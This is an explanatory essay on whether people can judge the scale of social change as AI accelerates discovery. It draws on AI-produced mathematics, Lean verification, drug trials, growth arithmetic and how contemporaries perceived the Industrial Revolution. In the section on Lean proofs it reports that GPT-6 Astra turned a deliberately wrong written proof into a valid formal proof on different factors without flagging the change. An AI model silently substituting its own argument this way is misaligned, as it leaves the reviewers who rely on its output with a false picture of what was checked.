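# Can people judge how much society is changing while AI speeds up discovery?

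## What does it mean to assess the size of a social change?

Assessing the size of a social change means judging how much the ways people work, earn, stay healthy and govern themselves differ between two dates. Historians normally do this with decades of hindsight. With artificial intelligence (AI), people are trying to do it while the change is still going on and AI systems are helping to produce new mathematics, drug candidates, software and further AI systems. Some observers think a historic acceleration has begun. Others see little out of the ordinary, because streets, hospitals and offices resemble those of five years ago. One possible reason they disagree is that the speed of discovery itself makes the size of the change hard to judge.

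In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in the opening lines of his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He also called the situation "much less weird than it seems like it should be", noting that robots were not walking the streets, most people did not talk to AI all day, and people still died of disease. Kahn (2025), in the Fortune column *Past the event horizon*, reported that some readers accused Altman of hype. Kahn explained that AI researchers use "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and that Altman claimed only "a larval version" of this, in which human researchers use AI tools to build better AI.

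Sixteen months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went further and said that the singularity "has now begun". He was speaking on 17 October to economists, bankers and policymakers at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok, and he later published the lecture in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He quoted Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, to define "singularity".

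Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, which would speed up progress and create still greater minds at still shorter intervals. He called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. This bears on judging social change because people estimate the size of a change by applying what they know of how the world works, and Vinge expected that knowledge to stop applying. He also expected talk of the singularity to become commonplace as it drew near, but thought the event would still come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who set it off.

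One participant in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* doubted that the models would fail completely, because other creatures survive among humans with models that cover only the human behaviour that matters to them. By analogy, people might still draw simple, correct conclusions about a world they could not fully understand. If so, their judgement would get worse in some areas and stay reliable in others.

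In *Import AI 480*, Clark defines the singularity more loosely than Vinge did, as the period in which science and technology advance faster than humans can make sense of the results. Vinge might well have objected, because he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is close to what Clark describes. Clark's definition also includes the difficulty of judging change, so it would be circular to use the singularity, defined this way, to explain that difficulty.

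### Capability, discovery, diffusion and societal change

Both men move quickly between things that need separate names. Capability is what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it for that. An AI-driven discovery is a new scientific, mathematical or technical result to which an AI system contributed substantially. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into the work of firms, institutions and households. The magnitude of societal change is how different work, income, health, institutions and daily life are from what they were at an earlier date.

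The history of one drug candidate shows how much these can differ. Rentosertib is an experimental treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. Its developer used one AI system to choose the protein the drug acts on and another to design the molecule, according to the Insilico Medicine press release *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, a report on a Turkish technology site, says that the early discovery work took 18 months and involved testing 78 molecules, while drug developers usually need four to five years to get a molecule ready for human trials.

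Then the pace dropped. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3. That is encouraging, but the trial was small and measured the effect over only 12 weeks. A Phase III trial, the large test that normally comes before a request for approval, is to follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and better software for designing molecules will not shorten that period. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September 2026 and quoted the lead investigator, who expects three to four years from the start of the trial to final approval "under favorable conditions". That points to 2029 or 2030. But AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites an estimate by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that only 25 to 30 percent of drugs in Phase III move on to the next step.

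Diffusion has not started. Only trial participants take rentosertib, and AIAIAI.FYI found that as of October 2026 no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval. (Developers disagree about how much AI must contribute for a drug to fit that description.) If regulators do approve rentosertib, doctors still have to prescribe it and someone has to pay for it. The change in society, longer lives for people with one lung disease, would come last and has not happened yet. An accurate count of newly designed molecules can therefore show a boom while an accurate count of patients treated outside trials shows zero.

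Clark's lecture gives more evidence about capability than about discovery or diffusion. Clark cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, on which the best score rose from 8 percent in January 2025 to 67.7 percent, and FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, on which it rose from 2 to 94 percent. On discovery, he listed proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems and drugs already in trials. His most concrete figure for diffusion came from his own company, whose researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. He also acknowledged the bottleneck, noting that many proposed drugs help little if clinics can test only a few.

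To illustrate the size of societal change, he gave a scenario in which US gross domestic product (GDP) reaches $44 trillion by 2030. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030* points out that this number is not a forecast. Anthropic's economists modelled three cases, with separate assumptions about what AI can do and how fast businesses adopt it. In the middle case, AI can perform half of all knowledge work by 2030, but GDP is only 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI, in part because companies do not use AI for every task it could do. In the extreme case, AI does nearly all knowledge work, businesses adopt it rapidly, and the gain is 32.4 percent. A listener who judged the economic effect from the test scores alone would leave out the assumption about adoption.

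### Pace, magnitude and the people who judge them

Pace is how much changes per year, while magnitude is how much changes in total between two dates. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* separates the two with a thought experiment in which all the ideas, discoveries and technologies of the century from 1925 to 2025 arrive within ten years. The technical change is equally large but ten times as fast. This isolates the question of whether people living through the ten-year version would misjudge the change more badly than people living through the hundred-year one.

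A person can underestimate the pace of a change while overestimating its size, or the reverse. For example, someone may believe that AI systems have stopped improving, which underestimates the pace, and that they have already wiped out most junior office jobs, which very likely overestimates the size. Both kinds of error can cause harm. Clark told the IMF audience that he had spent ten years urging governments to build electricity capacity and data centres, and that few policymakers listened. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, warned of the opposite mistake. According to The Business Times' *AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards and ethical framework*, she said that AI could deliver negative shocks if it failed to raise productivity as quickly as people hoped.

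It also matters who is judging. Members of the public notice diffusion when it affects their own jobs, bills or doctors, but they see little of test results or proofs directly. They may also adjust quickly. Altman observed that people go from amazement at a well-written paragraph to wondering when AI will write a whole novel. If so, their idea of normal shifts as the change happens.

Experts can judge change better than other people, but usually only in their own field. A mathematician can recognise an important proof but may know no more than anyone else about what is happening to wages. Economists are better placed to judge wages, and many of them are worried. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that hundreds of them had signed "We Must Act Now", a statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and other economists.

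Officials have to act on whatever figures exist. At the Bangkok meetings Georgieva cited an IMF study that found AI might transform or newly create about 10 percent of jobs and predicted that repetitive work would disappear. She called the net effect positive. KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026), which reported her remarks, cautioned that nobody yet fully understands the impact on jobs. The same week Erin Browne, an undersecretary at the US Treasury, complained that the IMF was too fixated on risks, according to The Business Times. Browne disagreed about whether the shock will be good or bad, and people who disagree completely about that can still agree that it will be big.

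Staff at AI companies see new systems before anyone else and work in some of the places where AI is most widely used, which could lead them to overestimate how much has changed elsewhere. They also have money and reputations at stake. Clark openly described himself as both a narrator of events in AI and one of the people behind them. None of this shows that he is wrong, but his testimony is stronger on what AI systems can do, which he can observe, than on the lives of people who have never used his company's products.

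### Doubling time and exponential growth

Many claims about AI depend on exponential growth, which means growth by a constant factor in each equal period. The time a quantity takes to double, called its doubling time, therefore stays the same. A quantity that starts at Q₀ and has doubling time T equals Q₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. The table compares two exponentially growing quantities with one that grows linearly, all starting at 1.

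| Years elapsed | Adds 1 every year | Doubles every five years | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 4.0 | 1,024 |

After one year the straight line and the yearly doubling are equal, so an observer could not tell them apart. After ten years they differ by a factor of 93. The middle column shows that exponential growth can be slow, since a quantity that doubles every five years stays behind the straight line until about year 23. Doubling every five years is also roughly the pace of Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which the economy grows by 15 percent a year. With yearly compounding, the economy would double in just under five years. Financial Express gives about four and a half years, which is closer to the result for continuous compounding.

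Altman wrote of exponential progress that "it always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The last column shows this pattern. In year 5 the quantity is 32, up from 1 five years earlier, and five years later it will be 1,024. In year 10 it is 1,024, up from 32 five years earlier, and five years later it will be 32,768. The ratio is 32 in both directions at every point on the curve. People at any earlier point would also have seen a steep rise ahead, so seeing one is no evidence that growth has just sped up. Evidence of a speed-up would have to come from a shortening doubling time.

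A doubling time for one quantity also can't be assumed to apply to another. A test score of 67.7 percent cannot double, because the maximum is 100 percent. The number of AI-designed molecules could double every year while the number of approved ones stayed at zero.

### What would count as a yes

Large social changes are hard to judge at any speed, because a new medicine, a lost profession and a different kind of school can't be added up in a common unit, and the effects fall unevenly. KSAT reported that Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, compared AI to the opening of world trade, which created great wealth overall but took away the livelihoods of many millions of factory workers. How big that change seems to someone depends on where they live. Any difficulty caused by the pace of discovery would be in addition to these.

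For faster change to make people's judgement worse, their errors must grow as a share of the change. Suppose a person always perceives four fifths of any change. This person misses 2 units of a 10-unit change and 20 units of a 100-unit change. The second error is ten times larger, but the judgement is no worse because the missed share is the same. It would be worse if the person missed a fifth of a change spread over a century but half of the same change when it happened within a decade. The errors also need not all be in the same direction. If some people overestimate more and others underestimate more, the average may stay accurate while any single opinion becomes less reliable.

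One reason to expect such errors is that the same delay in learning about a change produces a larger error when the change is faster. If someone's estimate of a growing quantity is always one year out of date, it will be 87 percent of the present level when the quantity doubles every five years, 50 percent when it doubles every year, and 12.5 percent when it doubles every four months. This applies only to whatever is actually doubling. A year-old picture of AI capability may be badly wrong while a year-old picture of hospitals or schools is still nearly right.

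Measuring any of these errors requires a true value to compare the judgement with, and nobody has one yet for the present wave of AI. The evidence has to come from cases where the outcome is known: earlier upheavals in which people recorded what they thought was happening, experiments in which people estimate a growth curve that the experimenter chose, and forecasts whose target dates have passed.

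## How fast are AI-driven discoveries arriving, and how many have been checked?

People can't judge how new discoveries affect society until someone has checked which ones are real. The most prominent AI-driven discoveries of 2026 came from mathematics, where checking should be easier than in other fields because a proof requires no laboratory or patients. Even in mathematics, discoveries were announced faster than they were checked.

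The announcements also grew larger over the year. In May OpenAI published a disproof of a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, which Paul Erdős had raised in 1946. A disproof of the Jacobian conjecture followed in July, ten results on 1 August, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September and 722 manuscripts on 6 October. OpenAI sorted those manuscripts into 372 groups of related results, about 37 times the number of results it released in August. That increase reflects publishing policy as well as the speed of the models, because OpenAI chose the date of each release and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the August results as a selection.

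### The Jacobian conjecture

The July result was the easiest to check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, asked the company's model Claude Fable 5 about the Jacobian conjecture while watching the World Cup final, then posted a formula on X that disproved it. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into a new list using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

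Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the conjecture in its general form in 1939. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* recalls that Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, two famous mathematicians, were among those who claimed proofs, and that other people found subtle errors in every one. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes out Alpöge's counterexample, a map with three parts:

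f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which computer algebra can confirm quickly. Yet the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), and a reader can check two of them by hand. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y is zero, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so f₁ is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, f₂ is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and f₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to more than one point.

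Two leading mathematicians, Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman, confirmed the result, according to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026). Others soon built on it. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates the counterexample to 19 July, an infinite family of further examples to 20 July and a geometric explanation to 23 July. Gao then extended the construction to every dimension above two, and credits Claude Fable 5 with helping on the proofs and writing. The two-dimensional version, the oldest, is still open.

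### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The equations describe how liquids and gases move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether such a flow always stays smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offers $1 million for each solution.

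The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They spent another 17 hours on a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check it. The proof relies on an outside force on the fluid, which Clay's statement of the problem allows.

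Clay responded on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but called its review "deliberately unhurried", as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported. Its rules require a solution to be in print for at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians, so it cannot award the prize before September 2028. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, claimed a blowup without any outside force. They had not yet released numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check their paper.

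The October release posed a different problem for checkers because it contained 372 groups of results at once. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every published result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of mathematics the model still can't do.

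Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs in some and correcting claims in others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's explanation that an internal audit found it, while a later Infobae article, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

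OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, 0.4 percent of the total, and withdrew or revised 17 in all, or 2.4 percent. Both figures are minimums because experts had barely begun to read the rest. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version by late November.

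Opinions of the writing varied as well. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them by email. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than he had seen before. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics. Each had seen a small part of the collection, so all three may be right about what they read.

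### What a Lean proof settles

A traditional referee reads an argument line by line, looking for a step that does not follow. The Lean software can do this check once someone has written the definitions, theorem and proof as code. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. This can save a great deal of reading. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on the blog of the software company noze, points out that someone checking OpenAI's August results could read 12 formal statements instead of a 249-page document.

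People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the problem they care about, because a computer will also certify a proof of the wrong theorem. This matters most when a proof is too long for anyone to read. On 20 November, Alpöge, working with Claude, released such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in 17 million lines of Lean code. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99 percent certain.

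OpenAI handled another Millennium problem similarly. On 26 October it said a model had proved half of the Yang–Mills problem by showing that the theory physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that a committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, declared itself satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

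A valid Lean proof also does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They took the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a wrong proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn their argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that the code had passed could easily conclude that the written argument was sound.

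The same thing happened on a larger scale with the Navier–Stokes proof. In one estimate, OpenAI's paper bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. Another estimate, on pressure, has a different bound and a different argument in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem more than it supports the paper's written proof, and anyone who uses a lemma from the paper can't rely on that check.

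Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no automatic translator can be perfect, because resolving every ambiguity in written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to predict whether any given computer program will ever stop, and no algorithm can do this for every program. Their argument concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how often translations go wrong in practice. Their examples can't be used for this either, because they picked them to illustrate translation errors.

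Finally, people may know that a theorem is true long before they know why. For centuries they learned both at once, because the only way to check a proof was to follow it. In a footnote to his Riemann announcement, Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. An explanation of the Jacobian counterexample came within four days, but nobody can say how long it will take to explain a proof of 17 million lines.

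### How a backlog builds up

If a careful referee needs 40 hours per manuscript, checking the 722 manuscripts would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. A hundred mathematicians who each gave four hours a week would need about 72 weeks. The 40-hour figure is an assumption, and the total would be about 4 person-years at 10 hours per manuscript or 64 at 160 hours.

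Lean reduces this time considerably. If 42 percent of the manuscripts had complete Lean proofs and a specialist could check each formal statement in two hours, checking them would take about 600 hours. The remaining 58 percent would still take about 9 person-years. Most of the possible saving therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI or others can formalise the rest.

Whether reviewers ever catch up depends on how many new results arrive. If a results arrive each year and reviewers can check c of them, the backlog grows by a − c each year whenever a is larger than c. If arrivals keep doubling while the number of reviewers stays the same, the backlog grows faster each year. The table assumes that reviewers can check 722 manuscripts a year and that the number of new manuscripts starts at 722 a year and doubles annually.

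| Year | New manuscripts | Total so far | Checked so far | Waiting | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 722 | 722 | 722 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,444 | 2,166 | 1,444 | 722 | 67% |
| 3 | 2,888 | 5,054 | 2,166 | 2,888 | 43% |
| 4 | 5,776 | 10,830 | 2,888 | 7,942 | 27% |

In this example the reviewers never slow down, but by the fourth year they have checked only about a quarter of everything published. Faster discovery has reduced the share of the record that is reliable, which is the condition for pace itself to make judgement worse. A cautious observer who counts only verified results would miss most of the real ones, but counting every announcement would include all the false ones.

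The capacity to check discoveries may grow, because AI can help with checking too. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches between a Navier–Stokes lemma and its Lean version, it found the missing derivative in 3 minutes and 24 seconds. They then traced the difference through the code themselves. If models can find most errors and people only have to confirm them, each reviewer can check far more manuscripts.

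Reviewers can also skip some manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean verification. If the same share of the whole collection deserved attention, referees would face about 170 manuscripts and fewer than four person-years of work. This is only an illustration, because his selection wasn't a random sample and he judged relevance for one field only. Sorting the manuscripts also takes work. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts, for which OpenAI had published a guide of about 40 pages.

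Discoveries outside mathematics usually take longer to check. No software can certify that a drug works, so the makers of rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, have to follow each patient in their large trial for a year.

### Who deserves the credit

A correct proof may not be a new one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. This was useful, since relevant work is often scattered and hard to find, but it produced no new theorems.

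OpenAI's August results were less clear-cut. The company had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Experts who studied the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results drew on ideas from recent mathematical literature without properly citing them. Such results can still be new and correct, but the model contributed less on its own than the announcement suggested, and the experts needed days of reading to discover this. A Lean check could not have revealed it, because Lean tests only whether an argument is valid.

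The dispute over Navier–Stokes is harder to settle. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for almost a year on closely related problems and had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They released their results on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster asked whether the company's system had drawn on their work, but said he was not making an accusation. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before its release, and said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, including through training. OpenAI holds the evidence, so outsiders have to rely on its word. Alpöge is not neutral either, because he works for a rival. OpenAI did recognise the pair's priority on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

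### Why the number of discoveries says little about their importance

Long before these disputes, economists had worried that discovery was slowing down. Clark told his IMF audience that for half a century most countries had seen research productivity fall while the number of researchers grew rapidly. The best-known evidence for this comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* in 2020. They treat the growth that comes from new ideas as the product of two things:

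growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays at 2 percent a year while the number of researchers doubles, each researcher contributes half as much to growth as before. Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort rose while research productivity fell across many fields.

Clark argued that AI has now changed the situation. That may be right, and there are signs of it in AI research itself. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year ago. But the mathematical results don't show whether the wider economy has changed too. Bloom and his co-authors measured ideas by their effects, such as denser computer chips and higher crop yields, so a new theorem would count only once it improved something of that kind.

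It is also unclear how to count the effort. The Navier–Stokes project used at most 880,000 agent-hours, which is nearly 490 years of full-time work for one person. Its productivity was extremely high if only the human staff count as researchers, but perhaps unremarkable if the agents count too. The October results each took far less computing, but they answered different and probably easier questions, so the drop in computing is weak evidence that research became more efficient.

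Even within mathematics, the total depends on what is counted. The October release can be counted as 722 manuscripts or 372 groups of results, and one wrong sign led to the removal of three manuscripts. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had chosen some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. A system that can invent its own questions can produce almost any number of answers, including some that nobody may have been looking for.

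A problem's fame is also a poor guide to how much its solution matters. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that the Jacobian counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" beyond the fact that there are a great many polynomials, which machines can search more easily than people can. He still considered it a significant achievement for AI. He may be underrating its mathematical value, since others quickly put it to use. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) adapts it to build counterexamples to another conjecture. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, called OpenAI's proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. He thought they could learn much more from solving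 the other half of the problem, because it may explain why quarks bind together to form protons and neutrons.

Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis is true, so a single proof of it would establish all of them. A proof can also make other discoveries redundant. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, one of the most striking claims in the October release was that a certain function has no zeros in a region where the Riemann hypothesis also rules them out. Six weeks later Alpöge announced his proof of the full hypothesis, which would make that partial result unnecessary, though a tally of discoveries would still list both.

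## Did people in earlier upheavals know what they were living through?

Historians usually date the British Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1830, when manufacturers moved cotton spinning from cottages into mills and James Watt and other engineers greatly improved the steam engine. Many people who lived through those years wrote about the new machines with amazement. Far fewer expected economic growth to last, and the leading economists of the time had good reasons to think it could not.

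### Why the economists expected growth to end

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Thomas Malthus his essay on population in 1798, and David Ricardo his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1817. *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2010) sets out the argument they shared. Production needs labour, capital and land. A country can add workers and capital, but its land is fixed, and almost everything people made came from the land. More woollen cloth required more pasture for sheep, and more iron required more woodland, because smelters burned charcoal. As the economy grew, farmers had to take over poorer soil or work the good soil harder, so each additional worker or pound of capital produced less than the one before, until growth stopped. Ricardo thought the "laws of nature" made this outcome permanent.

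Wrigley points out that, on this theory, faster growth would only end sooner and more abruptly. An economist in 1800 who noticed growth speeding up could reasonably have taken it as a sign that the limit was near.

Wrigley (2003) recalls in a lecture to the British Academy that Malthus expected an unchecked population to grow geometrically, or exponentially, while the food supply could at best grow by equal steps. In Malthus's own example, every 25 years the population doubles and the food supply increases by its original amount. After 225 years there are 512 times as many people but only 10 times as much food. Malthus therefore understood exponential growth very well, but he was wrong about which quantities could grow that way.

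According to *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of Wrigley's book, the historical record also supported the economists, who described what had actually happened in earlier periods of industrial advance, notably in the Netherlands.

They missed the importance of coal, which holds energy that plants captured over millions of years and so does not depend on this year's harvest. Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, which he summarised on the economics site VoxEU, imply that coal supplied half of all energy in the first decade of the 18th century, 79 percent a century later and 92 percent in the 1850s. When Ricardo wrote about the limits of land, about four fifths of the country's energy already came from coal. Nobody had such estimates at the time, and the figures would have shown no sudden break anyway. Coal consumption per head doubled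 about every 50 years for three centuries, and this growth was new because it did not stop.

### What people noticed

Wrigley calls the Industrial Revolution for the most part "imperceptible to contemporaries". He thinks an ordinary person in the 1790s would have been astonished to hear that Britain was going through a revolution more important than the one in France. But in *Editor's Introduction*, a survey of research on the period, the economic historian Mokyr calls the idea that contemporaries were unaware of the change "patently false".

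Many people who lived through the Industrial Revolution support Mokyr's view. The journalist William Combe wrote in 1789 that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, which could spin more than 4,000 threads at once from one water wheel, had foreshadowed "a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) quotes this and several later examples. In 1812 the poet Robert Southey complained that "a tremendous change has been going on" for 40 years and had left most people worse off. Two years later Patrick Colquhoun, a merchant and statistician, wrote that the progress of manufactures in the previous 30 years "exceeds all credibility". Ricardo himself added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his book because he worried about its effect on employment.

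The two historians disagree less than it seems. Mokyr notes that Wrigley, too, considers the classical economists well informed about the technology of their day. Mokyr also accepts that nobody in 1815 could tell whether the progress of manufactures was temporary or the start of something lasting. Contemporaries saw the machines and how fast they spread, but they could not tell how long the growth would continue, which mostly determined the eventual size of the change.

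Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, which made this harder to judge because many people suspected that the war had artificially created the boom in manufacturing. When peace brought a slump, they seemed to be right. Hardy argues that only the recovery of the early 1820s allowed people to look back over 50 years and see a lasting transformation. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone who had left the country before 1792 and now returned would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered".

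How much people noticed also depended on where they lived. The new industry was concentrated in a few districts, so Jane Austen, who lived mostly in the south of England, is a misleading guide to what other people saw. The familiar picture of cotton mills and steam engines fits Manchester but not Birmingham, which had older industries.

Some contemporaries erred in the other direction and probably overestimated what steam had already achieved. Colquhoun gave the steam engine a prominent place in his account, and in 1824 Liverpool backed a campaign for a statue of James Watt in Westminster Abbey. Yet steam had hardly affected the economy as a whole. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) cites an estimate that without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower. For a long time most users found water power cheaper. The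 admirers of steam were right about its future importance, however. Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and 1.7 million in 1870.

Political interests also influenced what people noticed. Free traders described cotton as a triumph of open competition, while reformers used the mills to show what factory work did to people's health and morals. Both groups had reason to focus on the same few industries, and Hardy suspects this drew attention away from small workshops and the slower growth of manufacturing in earlier centuries.

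### When the name appeared

The phrase "industrial revolution" caught on much later than the changes it describes. Historians long credited it to two French-speaking writers of the 1830s, Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui and Natalis de Briavoinne, though Mokyr notes that later research has traced it further back. Friedrich Engels used it in 1845 in his German-language book on the English working class, which did not appear in English until 1887. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest English example was from 1848. Shapiro (2013), in *Further Antedating of "Industrial Revolution"*, found one from 1843, but it refers to a proposal to put manufacturing under a government commissioner. The term became popular only after 1884, when Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the industrial revolution were published.

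The general public therefore learned the name about half a century after the period ended. That delay is weak evidence that people were unaware of the change. As Mokyr remarks, few people in the Roman Empire thought of themselves as living in classical antiquity. Combe had already used the word "revolution" for the cotton industry in 1789, without needing a name for the whole era.

### How large was it?

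Historians still disagree about the size of the change, even with hindsight. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British growth that became the standard account. From the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised them sharply downwards. The table shows annual percentage growth in national income per head, as Mokyr reports it.

| Period | Deane and Cole | Crafts |
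|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

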